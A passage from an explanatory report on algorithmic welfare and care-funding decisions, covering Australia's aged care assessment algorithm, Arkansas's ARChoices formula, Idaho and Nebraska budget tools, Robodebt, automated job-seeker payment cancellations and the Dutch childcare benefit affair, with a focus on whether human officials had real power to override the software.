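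A Senate committee has come to a similar view. Three days after the programme began, the Senate asked its Community Affairs References Committee to examine it, in *Support at Home Program* (2025). In late November 2026 the committee recommended that clinicians be able to override the assessment algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026), a doctor's short summary of the interim report, says that the committee wants the law changed immediately and blames flawed scoring for delays that push people into hospital or residential care too early. The doctor sensibly adds that a power to override does not repair the algorithm itself. Most applicants will still get whatever level the algorithm produces, and an assessor is more likely to notice one startling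 result than an error that places everybody with poor eyesight a level too low.

The government has rejected a general override and legislated for an escalation pathway instead, which it expects to open on 11 January 2027.

| Proposal | Who could change the level | On what ground | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruston's bill | Qualified assessors | Clinical judgement that the output is wrong | Passed by the Senate, according to the petition; blocked in the House |
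| Ombudsman's recommendation | Assessment delegates | The outcome is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests | The department "noted" it |
| Senate committee | Clinicians | A general power to override | Recommended in the interim report |
| Escalation pathway | A delegate in the department, on an assessor's advice | The tool cannot properly assess a complex condition | Legislated; expected to start in January 2027 |

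Rae accepted six of the Ombudsman's ten recommendations, and said the department had accepted the others at least in principle. He argued that there had "always been human oversight", because a person carries out every assessment. By the counterfactual test, that is not control over the level. He also said, correctly, that escalation and override are "importantly different". Under the pathway, an assessor can advise that the tool is unsuitable for someone, and if a delegate in the department agrees, the department will use what Rae called "an alternate clinically informed approach". Liao had described an earlier version in which assessors could change the inputs but the algorithm still determined the funding. If Rae's description holds in practice, the new version will, for the first time since November 2025, allow somebody to give a person a different level of ongoing home support from the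 one the algorithm produced.

The delegate who decides will work in the department and will not usually have met the applicant. The ground for changing a result is also narrow, because an assessor has to show that the person's condition is too complex for the tool. That is harder to show for a woman with ordinary arthritis and failing sight whose level is too low, and she would still have to rely on a correction of her answers or an internal review. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called the government's plan "a sensible approach" but wanted independent advocates involved and the appeal rights made clear. With about half a million assessments expected in a year, much will depend on how readily delegates accept an assessor's advice and whether assessment organisations feel free to send it. The government has set aside A$18.1 million to review and refine the algorithms, and has promised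 to publish an independent review of them in the first half of 2027.

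## Medicaid home care in Arkansas: nurses and appeal officers bound by the same formula

In January 2016, nearly ten years before Australia barred assessors from changing a funding level, Arkansas took a similar decision away from its nurses. It merged two home care programmes into one called ARChoices, for elderly and disabled people who need enough help to qualify for a nursing home. ARChoices is part of Medicaid, the health insurance for people on low incomes that the federal and state governments fund jointly. A nurse from the state's Department of Human Services (DHS) still assessed each person every year, but a formula now set how many weekly hours of care the state would pay for. Anyone who lost hours could appeal. Hearings were a reasonable way to correct a nurse's mistake but were poorly suited to finding a fault in the software or arguing that the formula gave too little.

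### How the formula set a person's hours

*ARChoices*, a handout from Legal Aid of Arkansas, which sued the state, describes how the nurses' role changed. Until 2013, a nurse asked about 30 questions and decided how many hours of care a person would get. DHS then introduced an electronic questionnaire with more than 280 questions, but the nurse still decided. From 2016, the nurse asked the same questions, but software calculated the hours using a formula called Resource Utilization Groups. The formula came from interRAI, an international network of health researchers whose tools many American states use.

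Only about 60 of the answers affected the hours. The software scored them and used a flowchart to place each person in one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of weekly hours. Most people could get fewer than 40 hours, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled-care tool*. People who met special criteria, such as dependence on a breathing machine or intravenous feeding, got more.

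A few answers could decide which group a person was placed in. Nurses scored tasks such as getting on and off the toilet from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent), where 3 meant limited assistance and 4 extensive assistance. For some people, a 3 instead of a 4 on any of a handful of items meant dozens fewer hours of care a month. Suppose a woman needs only a steadying hand on most days but needs lifting on bad ones. One nurse might reasonably score her 3 and another 4. If the flowchart branches between those scores, the two nurses' answers put her in different groups, though neither nurse has recorded anything false. Before 2016, a nurse who was unsure could have chosen a number of hours in between.

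The formula set only the proportions between groups, so Arkansas had to choose the actual hours. Legal Aid reports that DHS admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind its choice. The scale went up to 81 hours a week, but nobody had qualified for the maximum by September 2016. In November, only 158 people were in the group that received 46 hours. Under the old programmes, nurses could award up to 48 hours to an older person and 56 to a younger one.

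### The people who lost hours

A DHS review in May 2016 found that 47% of people in the programme, about 4,000, had lost hours. The department gave no figures for the size of the cuts. Of roughly 100 people who came to Legal Aid, most had been receiving at least 40 hours and had lost 20% to 60% of those hours. People with large cuts are the most likely to look for a lawyer, so these cases do not show the average cut. But a formula that keeps most people below 40 hours will tend to cut the most hours from people who had the most, who were presumably among the most disabled.

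Tammy Dobbs was one of them. She has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and has stiff hands, and a nurse had given her the maximum of 56 hours. In 2016 an assessor asked the usual questions, typed in the answers and told her she would get 32, although her condition had not improved. Dobbs pleaded with the assessor, who could do nothing. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid attorney who took up these cases, recalls nurses saying, "It's not me; it's the computer." By the counterfactual test, they were right that the computer determined the hours, although they still chose the scores.

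Bradley Ledgerwood, who also has cerebral palsy, sat on the city council of the small town of Cash. His mother had given up her job to look after him and the state paid her by the hour, so the cut reduced the family's income as well as his care. He and Ethel Jacobs, who was 90 and had Alzheimer's disease, became the first two plaintiffs.

### What an appeal could correct

After each assessment, DHS sent an 18-page report of the answers. Legal Aid told clients to check it for anything the nurse had recorded wrongly, and to bring witnesses and doctors' statements to the hearing. Appeals work well for this kind of mistake. If a man can prove that he needs extensive help on the toilet and the nurse scored him 3, a hearing officer can reject the score, and the corrected answers may put him in another group.

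The result could be absurd even when the answers were accurate and nothing on the form needed correcting. In one of De Liban's examples, an assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. De Liban also said that catching pneumonia could reduce someone's hours by moving them to a different branch of the flowchart. Brant Fries, interRAI's president, denied this.

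Legal Aid also advised clients to show that the new hours were too few by describing the baths and meals they would miss. Before 2016, a nurse could have acted on that evidence. But the state's rule now tied the hours to the group, and even a hearing officer who believed the client would have needed some authority to depart from the rule. Few seem to have found any. De Liban says that 196 people appealed during one period before the first court ruling and only nine won, most of them Legal Aid clients who won on procedural grounds.

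The trial of Jacobs's case in October 2016 made it hard to believe that the success rate was low because most of the cuts were correct. De Liban asked Fries to work out Jacobs's group himself from her assessment. After a break, a lawyer for the state told the court that the software had used the wrong calculation and that DHS would restore her hours.

The company that supplied the software had installed a version of the formula that ignored diabetes. Fries later reported that this had left about 19% of beneficiaries worse off. He did not consider it an error, because New York used the same version and he thought the choice between the two versions was marginal. His report nevertheless rated the other version slightly better for Arkansas. The company had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which its president called "an error on our part". This produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly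 lowered their hours.

A hearing officer had little chance of finding either problem, because the answers on the form were right and the mistake was in a calculation that nobody at the hearing could repeat. The director of the responsible DHS division and his senior staff testified that they did not understand the formula and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. Yet when officials learned of the cerebral palsy fault, some suggested in emails that people who had not appealed had given up their right to object. Another official eventually wrote that compensating them "feels like the right thing to do".

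Appealing was also risky. People who appealed within ten days kept their old hours until the hearing, but if they lost, they owed DHS for the extra care. Those who won faced the same formula at the next annual assessment. Dobbs got her hours back after the federal ruling, but lost them again when DHS reintroduced the formula with better notices. She appealed, and DHS restored her hours without saying why. Osman, Paul and Weil (2025), in *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare*, point out that a successful appeal does not change the algorithm, so the next person has to fight the same problem from the beginning.

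### What the courts decided

Legal Aid sued in federal court in May 2016. Ledgerwood and Jacobs relied on the constitutional right to due process (fair procedure before the government takes something away), the Medicaid Act and disability law, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Legal Aid Files Lawsuit Against DHS* (2016). In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), Judge D. Price Marshall Jr. of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas held that DHS had not given Jacobs adequate notice of why it was cutting her care. He rejected her claim that DHS lacked ascertainable standards, meaning criteria that people can find out, and dismissed her complaints about the hearing process without a final ruling on them. Jacobs died eleven days after the judge announced his decision.

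DHS then rewrote its notices to list which answers had changed since the previous year. This would help someone whose nurse had recorded a wrong score. It was less useful to people like Dobbs, whose needs had stayed the same while the method changed, and it did not increase anyone's hours.

In the next suit, seven people, including Ledgerwood, challenged the rule itself. They argued in state court in January 2017 that DHS had adopted the formula without telling the public enough about it, and said it had cut their hours by an average of 43%. Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily stopped DHS from reducing their care, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld his order that November. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the court also held that they did not have to go through the department's own appeals first, which spared them months of hearings about their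 scores before they could challenge the rule in court.

On 14 May 2018 Griffen ruled for them because, according to Arkansas DHS's *Court Ordered Information*, the public notice of the new rule had not mentioned the nature and significance of the change in method. He barred DHS from using the formula on anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. He did not hold that the formula gave people too little care, so DHS could adopt the same formula again with a better public notice.

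DHS tried to do so within days, through an emergency rule that needed no public notice. Griffen suspended that rule and held the department in contempt. The state's Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding 5–2 the following April, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt-of-court order* reports. In the meantime, DHS held five public hearings and adopted the formula through the ordinary process, and Griffen lifted his ban in October 2018. A chairman of the legislative panel that approved the rule told disabled people in the audience that this was "not the system we want".

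The ban also delayed decisions about care. DHS said it had no other approved way to assess people, and by the end of August 1,869 new enrollees were waiting for care hours and 2,411 existing ones were overdue for reassessment. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care* quotes Luke Mattingly, who ran a care agency and thought the cuts wrong, as saying, "If you have zero hours right now, 30 hours still goes a long way."

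### Idaho and the right to an explanation

A similar dispute in Idaho concerned the formula itself. The state's budget tool for adults with developmental disabilities started with a fixed sum and adjusted it for each recorded need. In *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho gave the example of a plaintiff whose budget began at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 when the assessor entered her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made similar adjustments for the rest of the form. On appeal, a hearing officer could uphold the decision on someone's care plan or send it back, but had no authority to change the budget. The ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that brought the case, said that officers also felt they lacked the expertise to question the result.

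Around 2011, a new formula in Idaho cut some budgets by as much as 42%. The state called the formula a trade secret and refused to disclose it. Judge Lynn Winmill blocked the cuts. He also rejected the state's revised notice because it "does not explain which combination of factors actually affected each participant's budget" (quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts*, 2014).

Disclosure helped the plaintiffs more in Idaho than better notices did in Arkansas. It came out in court that the state had started with badly flawed data, thrown most of it away and built the tool on what remained. In March 2016 Winmill struck the formula down, and the state agreed to develop a new system. But according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, last updated in November 2025, Idaho had still not implemented a fair replacement, even though the court had appointed a special master in 2024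 to speed up the work.

### The case for the formula

While Griffen's ban was in force, Legal Aid asked for a return to the nurses' discretion. The federal agency that oversees Medicaid had approved ARChoices on the understanding that Arkansas would use an objective tool, and one of its officials, George Failla, wrote in an email that it "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". De Liban replied that federal regulations do not require an algorithm, and that before 2016 nurses had used an electronic assessment but still set the hours themselves. But the federal government paid about 70% of the cost, so Arkansas could not safely ignore the email.

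Arkansas similarly argued that nurses' decisions had been open to favouritism and that people with similar needs could get different hours. This is plausible, since two nurses with wide discretion will not always agree. Recipients answered that the state had shown no evidence of such bias. Australia's department, by contrast, could at least point to large regional differences in approvals. The formula also relied on nurses to score people consistently. De Liban says the same people got wildly different scores while their condition stayed the same, though Fries says studies suggest this rarely happens. If De Liban is right, the formula moved the inconsistency from nurses' decisions about hours to their scoring, and a single point could change someone's hours by more than any nurse would have thought reasonable.

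In the University of Michigan IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, Fries defends the formula by arguing that everyone might deserve more care, but a method backed by studies lets a state share out what it has. He accepts that most people cannot understand the formula and compares it to his washing machine, which is not simple either. But anyone can see whether a washing machine has worked. Dobbs could see that 32 hours were too few, but could not tell whether the cause was a policy, a score or a bug.

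But he did not defend how Arkansas used his formula. He says he recommends protecting existing recipients or changing their care gradually, and giving people some room to adjust the results, which would have left the nurses some discretion. He says Arkansas ignored this advice.

### What replaced it

Arkansas dropped the formula in January 2019 but did not give the nurses back their discretion. The new method estimated how many minutes of help a person needed with each task, such as dressing or eating, and capped the yearly cost. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Agencies late to get Medicaid proposals* lists caps of $30,000 for people who needed extensive help with moving, eating and using the toilet, $20,000 for those who needed it with two of these, and $5,000 for everyone else. Consultants for the nursing home association, whose members compete with home care, helped draft the rules, though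 DHS said it made all the policy decisions.

A count of minutes is easier to dispute at a hearing than a place in a flowchart, because a daughter can testify how long it takes to dress her father. But a cap limits what she can win, and the new assessment also decided who qualified for the programme. In *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, advocates who had fought the old formula write that the new system found 30% of people in the programme ineligible, and that many lost their care before they could appeal. One of them was Ginger Elder. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas' *Elder v. Putnam* (2021), DHS ended her care with a notice in March 2019 and did not give her a new plan, for about 30 hours a week, until June 2020. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023) reports that in 2023 the department settled a suit by three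 disabled people who said it had cut their care while their appeals were pending.

### Other states in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has a complete list of the formulas in use. Osman and colleagues at the research and advocacy group Upturn describe records requests to all 50 states. Fewer than half supplied documents, and four refused because private vendors owned the software. Upturn compared the eligibility algorithms of four states and Washington, DC, and found that the same person could get significantly different results, although all five applied the same federal requirement. In Nebraska, meeting minutes showed consultants offering to adjust the algorithm so that fewer current recipients would qualify.

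Missouri published a draft of its algorithm in 2018. Advocates and home care providers audited the draft with Upturn's help and projected that more than half of recipients would lose their care. After they took this projection to the state, the final version removed far fewer people, a change that individual appeals could not have achieved.

Nebraska began using an interRAI assessment to set budgets for people with developmental disabilities in July 2025. The answers produce an index of need, in which 1.0 is average, and the state uses thresholds to convert the index into a funding tier. *Implementation and Use of Assessment Tools for Developmental Disability Waiver Participants Report* (2026), from the state's health department (DHHS), compares the first 4,570 renewals under the new assessment with those under the previous tool.

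| Funding tier after renewal | Previous tool, 2018–2024 | interRAI, July 2025 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 77.3% | 53.2% |
| Higher | 12.5% | 24.2% |
| Lower | 10.2% | 17.2% |

The remaining interRAI cases moved between programmes or had no earlier tier to compare. More people gained than lost, and the department has a fair explanation for some of the reductions. Under the previous tool, people were reassessed only if their planning team asked, and nobody had much reason to ask when needs had fallen. The department's conclusion that outcomes are not materially different is harder to accept, because the share of renewals that changed tier roughly doubled.

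By September 2026, close to 900 Nebraskans had lost some of their funding, according to KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026). Ohio and Indiana were also introducing interRAI's tool at that time. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* describes a man called Doug who had one-on-one care at his day programme for 20 years and now watches from the side while others bowl. It also reports that 717 more people have received services since the change, which came as the state tried to clear a long waiting list.

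In Nebraska, supervisors review every assessment that would lower someone's tier. They check that documents support the answers, that the answers describe the person accurately and that the assessor followed the procedure. They can therefore catch the kind of mistake that an Arkansas hearing could correct, but the department's description doesn't mention any power to decide that accurate answers have produced too low a tier. The review falls short of the "actual power to intercede" that *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) uses to define human oversight.

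Nicholas Bessey, a Nebraskan with developmental disabilities, has asked a state court to stop the department from using the process until it complies with state law and due process, according to the National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*. In August 2026 the department hired the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal to review the assessment (Dunker, 2026, *Nebraska HHS hires consultant to review disability assessment tool*). The department had said an outside review would examine whether the assessment and tiers are reliable and valid, more than a year after it began using them to set people's budgets.

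## Australian welfare payments: checks removed, and a legal discretion never built into the software

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, usually without an official first checking that they owed any. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, later found the scheme, known as Robodebt, "neither fair nor legal". From 2022, the same agency also unlawfully cancelled some job seekers' benefits. Parliament had let officials choose whether to cancel a payment, but the software still cancelled it as soon as an official recorded a failure by the job seeker.

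### How income averaging created debts

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit for each fortnight depends on what they earned in it, so they get help when they have no work. Employers give the tax office a total for a period, which can be the whole financial year. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reprints the inquiry's overview of the scheme, the agency's computers compared the two sets of figures. If they differed and the recipient did not explain why, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period.

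Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses her job, and lives on welfare payments from January to June. She truthfully reports no earnings while she is on welfare. Her employer reports the total to the tax office and lists the full financial year as the period it covers.

| | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| On benefit | No | Yes |
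| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings per fortnight after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

She now appears to have hidden A$13,000. Under a simplified income test that cuts her benefit by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight, the software would calculate an overpayment of A$425 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,525 in total. The agency could add a 10% penalty to this debt, although she owes nothing.

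If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, the same calculation would have assigned A$2,000 to each fortnight she worked and created no debt. But exact dates would not have protected a casual worker whose pay varied from fortnight to fortnight while she was claiming.

### The checks that officials used to make

Services Australia, then called the Department of Human Services, had compared its records with the tax office's for years before Robodebt. Each year, staff selected for review about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply details of the recipient's pay. Officers sometimes averaged income too, often because the recipient agreed that the result matched what they had earned.

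Under Robodebt, the employer's total was enough to create a debt unless the recipient disproved it. The agency planned 866,857 reviews for three past financial years. Soon after the online system fully opened in September 2016, it was sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as officers had previously reviewed in a year. The government expected the wider budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure. The savings depended on as few staff as possible looking at cases.

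People who complained could still get a debt corrected if they had the evidence. But staff had deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters, and the agency told compliance officers to direct people back to the website. The law still allowed officers to ask employers for pay records, but the scheme made recipients responsible for obtaining them.

AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) describes this as a reversal of the burden of proof, which made many debts impossible to contest in practice. The agency's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months, but the reviews went back about five years. Some employers had closed, and some people did not want to ask a former boss for records because that would reveal they had been on welfare. Many former recipients had moved house and never got the letter.

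Answering the letter could also lead to a false debt. Some people logged on and confirmed the employer and yearly total shown, which were correct. Nobody had warned them that the software would then average the total. By 27 January 2017, the agency had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

Officials defended averaging as a last resort that used the best available evidence, because the agency applied it only after giving recipients a chance to correct the figures. The argument had some merit, since some people do under-report their earnings and have good reason to ignore a letter about it. But in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so the agency knew that most would probably not respond, often for reasons unrelated to guilt. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government,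 rejected the argument, advising that an averaged figure could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer had named.

### Reviewers who disagreed without stopping the scheme

Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had already reached much the same conclusion in individual cases. They set aside debts because averaging alone could not show what someone had earned in a given fortnight. They had the authority to do this because the legislation required actual fortnightly income, whereas hearing officers in Arkansas seem to have had no authority to depart from the formula. By the counterfactual test, the tribunal members had real control over the cases in front of them.

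The tribunal had no power over cases that were not brought to it. The agency did what the tribunal ordered for each successful applicant but went on averaging everyone else's income. It did not refer the rulings for appeal, although its arrangements required it to. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this first level, which made them easier to ignore. An appeal might have produced a ruling from a higher body that the agency could not treat as applying to only one person.

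The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme in 2017. In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with it. The department first sent the Ombudsman only newer, more favourable legal advice. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials supplied it but falsely said that the agency had since changed the proposal to deal with the concern. The Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules reflected the law, and ministers cited this for years as proof that the scheme was legal. The Ombudsman had the authority to object publicly, but officials had interfered with the information it would have used to decide whether to object.

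### Refunds, harm and findings of corruption

Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. The government recalculated the first recipient's debt as nil, hoping to end her case without a ruling. It settled the second case after advice from the Solicitor-General, and the court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt. In 2020 the government announced that it would repay A$746 million to about 381,000 people and write off A$1.751 billion in other debts. It settled a class action that November, on the day the trial was due to start.

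Refunds could not undo what people had already done to pay the debts. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* quotes the commission's finding that some took out loans, drew down their retirement savings or used credit cards. The debts are known to have contributed to the suicides of two young men, and the commission was confident there were other such deaths.

The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the resulting report, found serious corrupt conduct by two of them. Mark Withnell, a general manager at the welfare agency, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they prepared the proposal for ministers. Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The report found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister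 who had approved the scheme's development. The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because key statements they had made to the investigation were inadmissible in court and the remaining evidence was too weak for a criminal case. It also made no recommendations, saying the government had already carried out the Royal Commission's proposals on budget submissions and on dealing with the Ombudsman.

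In Elish's examples, the operator nearest the accident gets the blame. Robodebt had hardly any operators to blame, and for several years ministers and officials put the burden on recipients instead.

### A new choice for officials that the software ignored

The Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, penalises job seekers who miss compulsory tasks such as appointments and job applications. Private providers under government contract supervise most of these people and record their demerits. After five demerits, a Services Australia official assesses whether the person can meet the requirements. If so, the person enters the "penalty zone", where the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks' payment. After the third, the agency cancels the payment. The person gets nothing for four weeks and then has to apply again.

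Until April 2022, an official dealing with a third failure had to decide only whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If not, the law required the official to impose the penalty. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), this meant the official also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. The government's explanatory material gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

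The new discretion changed nothing in practice. If an official found no reasonable excuse, they recorded a failure and the computer cancelled the payment at once. The Ombudsman found that the software constrained officials' use of the discretion, and that officials did not try to use it.

These officials had real control over part of the decision, since they could prevent cancellation by accepting an excuse. They were only nominal reviewers of whether cancellation was appropriate. An official who found the penalty too harsh could perhaps have accepted a weak excuse, but the Ombudsman's report does not show whether anyone did. This is nearly the reverse of Australian home care, where the software allows an override that the law forbids. It also resembles fettering, except that nobody seems to have adopted a policy of always cancelling, because the agencies did not notice that there was a decision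 to make.

### How two agencies missed one word

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which runs the framework, had asked for the amendment. It told the Ombudsman that it had meant the new wording to "better reflect existing practice", so it planned no changes to the process. Its policy staff thought the lawyers understood how much of the process was automatic, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording would do. The lawyers said they had never designed the wording to support automated decisions.

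Services Australia came close to finding the problem in April 2021, before the bill reached Parliament. Its staff asked DEWR what removing "must" would mean and called a discussion "critically important". The two agencies met four days later. DEWR then wrote that it did not expect any change to policy or process, and Services Australia raised no further concern.

The routine checks could not have caught the mistake. DEWR tested whether its software followed the business rules, the instructions that staff write for programmers. The software did follow them, but the rules no longer matched the statute. A Services Australia team looked for decisions with no legal basis, but it assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful.

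External lawyers first warned DEWR of the problem in September 2023, while advising it on another matter. The department received draft advice in March 2024 and paused these cancellations on 4 July 2024. It made no public announcement that day and did not brief the Ombudsman until November. The Ombudsman accepted that it was unclear whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, but thought the department knew enough by March to act without delay. By continuing, DEWR had passed the risk of being wrong to job seekers. After the July pause, another 45 people lost their payments automatically under a separate provision before DEWR paused those cancellations too.

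### What happened when officials considered the cases

There were 985 unlawful cancellations under the amended provision, affecting 964 people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that 46% of those affected were First Nations people, who made up 16% of people using the employment service over most of the same period. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or serious difficulty with literacy.

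DEWR accepted the Ombudsman's recommendations and reviewed every case, some years after the payments stopped. It decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payment if an official had exercised the discretion properly. By 1 December 2025 the department had recommended compensation for 651 people, or 68%. It had paid 604 of them an average of about A$1,445, roughly the four weeks of benefit they had lost.

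A department reviewing its own unlawful decisions under public criticism may be more generous than an official making a routine decision, so 68% is probably too high. Even if the true figure were half that, the discretion would have changed the result for hundreds of people. That is hard to reconcile with DEWR's original belief that the amendment described existing practice.

The Ombudsman nevertheless found the compensation process neither fair nor reasonable. People whom DEWR turned down had to produce information about events up to three years old. Anyone with further losses, such as the cost of a loan, had to make a separate claim. The first letter did not tell them when the cancellation had happened. As with Robodebt, recipients had to supply old evidence because of the agency's mistake.

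The second investigation also gives reason to doubt that adding the choice to the software would have been enough, because officials will not spare someone a penalty over an illness that nobody has mentioned. They relied on providers for a job seeker's history, and the records the Ombudsman saw were often minimal and generic. Between July and September 2024, 61% of findings that a person could not meet the requirements were based on newly disclosed information. The outcome often depended on whether someone was willing and able to explain their circumstances to a stranger.

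### Penalties resume in 2026

On 26 October 2026, DEWR brought back some of the paused penalties. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports that these include cancelling the payments of people who do not reconnect with their employment service within four weeks. These cancellations affect far more people than the penalty for a third failure. The Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), a joint statement by five advocacy groups, says the agencies cancelled more than 80,000 payments under the returning rules in one year before the pause.

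The number of past cancellations that were unlawful is still in dispute. In the same statement, Economic Justice Australia, whose member centres advise people on social security, puts the number of people affected at about 310,000. *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (Cedar News, 2026) reports that the government has invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation. Both figures are far above the 964 in the Ombudsman's reports, which counted only one kind of cancellation. The Antipoverty Centre, a group that campaigns for welfare recipients, says in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026) that the restored powers allow cancellation without human oversight. If so, these cases have no official who could be given a second question to answer.

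### Different failures, different remedies

Officials had little discretion over the central question even before Robodebt, which people often describe as a loss of human discretion. The law tied each fortnight's benefit to that fortnight's income, so an officer who found that someone had earned nothing had to calculate the benefit on that basis. The scheme removed the work of finding out what people had earned. Its designers could have kept a strict rule and avoided most of the false debts by having someone obtain the pay records first. That would have been slow and expensive, and many of the debts were probably too small to be worth the effort, which is a good reason not to pursue them.

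In the job seekers' cases, an official already looked at the facts, but no one chose what should follow from them. More fact-finding alone would not have fixed this. DEWR needed to put a second question on the screen, stop the computer from acting until someone had answered it, and tell officials what they were now free to consider. This would have taken little work by comparison, since there were fewer than 500 such cancellations a year.

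Adding a reviewer to Robodebt would therefore have achieved little if the reviewer could see only the averaged figure. In the job seekers' cases, the computer would have cancelled the payment even if a reviewer had complete records.

### The planned law on automated decisions

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. It also called for published business rules and an auditing body, and the Ombudsman later faulted the aged care department on both points. The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle. Its acceptance of the framework and the auditing body was an agreement to consider them, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

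Publishing the rules might have helped in both episodes. Averaging is simple enough that a welfare adviser could have spotted the flaw quickly, and a rule to cancel payments whenever there was no reasonable excuse would have looked wrong to anyone who had read the amended statute. An independent auditor would have been useful too, though the Ombudsman's experience in 2017 suggests that an auditor would need the power to obtain documents and enough technical staff to run its own tests of a system.

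A general law would also have to settle whether software may exercise a discretion. Social security law already lets the head of DEWR arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the department head's own. But the Ombudsman's guidance says the courts have not clearly decided whether every discretion must be exercised by a person, and it advises agencies not to automate one without independent legal advice. If the law allows software to exercise discretion, an agency could code the word "may" in legislation as a list of exceptions, and officials would again be unable to respond to a circumstance that isn't on the list.

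In August 2025, two years after the commission reported, the Attorney-General's Department was still developing the framework and had published a consultation paper. The wait had already delayed a narrower safeguard, the Digital Protections Framework, which the 2022 amendments required the head of DEWR to make. It was to include rules on natural justice, transparency, freedom from bias and other protections for job seekers who use online services. DEWR had a draft but put it off to keep it consistent with the general reform. The Ombudsman thought the department should have made the rules and revised them later if necessary. When the cancellations resumed in October 2026, the Australian Council of Social Service said the framework was still not in place.

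## Dutch childcare benefit: officials and judges who held that the rule left no choice

From 2011 until October 2019, Dutch judges held that a parent who could not prove a small part of her childcare costs had to repay her whole childcare benefit, because they thought the law left them no choice. Then the Council of State (Raad van State), whose judicial division is the country's highest general administrative court, interpreted the same provisions differently and found that they allowed a smaller repayment. In the Australian job seekers' cases, software cancelled payments that officials could legally have left in place, whereas the Dutch judges were constrained only by their own reading of the law. The Council's *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021) is the judges' unusually frank review of their part in the affair.

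### How the benefit worked

Childcare benefit, introduced in 2005, helps working or studying parents pay for registered childcare. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a study of the affair, the government pays up to 96% of costs for families on low incomes and a third for those on high incomes. Parents pay the rest, known as the own contribution. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance and works out the final amount after the year ends, when it can ask for proof that the parent paid the childcare provider.

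The law required parents to account for the money but did not specify what should happen if they could account for only part of it. The tax authority decided that parents who could not prove they had paid all the year's costs had no right to any benefit. Suppose a woman's childcare costs €12,500 and the benefit covers 80%. She receives €10,000 in advance and owes €2,500 herself. If she can prove payments of only €12,000, then under the authority's decision she has no right to any of the €10,000.

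| | All-or-nothing reading | Proportionate reading |
|---|---|---|
| Costs that count | €0 | €12,000 |
| Benefit due (80%) | €0 | €9,600 |
| Advance received | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Repayment | €10,000 | €400 |

The right-hand column follows the method the government adopted in December 2019. A decree in the official gazette, Staatscourant (2019), gives a similar example, in which a parent has paid €9,500 of a €10,000 bill and the tax authority calculates her benefit on the €9,500. Repayments in real cases under the old reading could be just as disproportionate. In one case that critics often cite, a parent who could not account for €190 had to repay thousands of euros.

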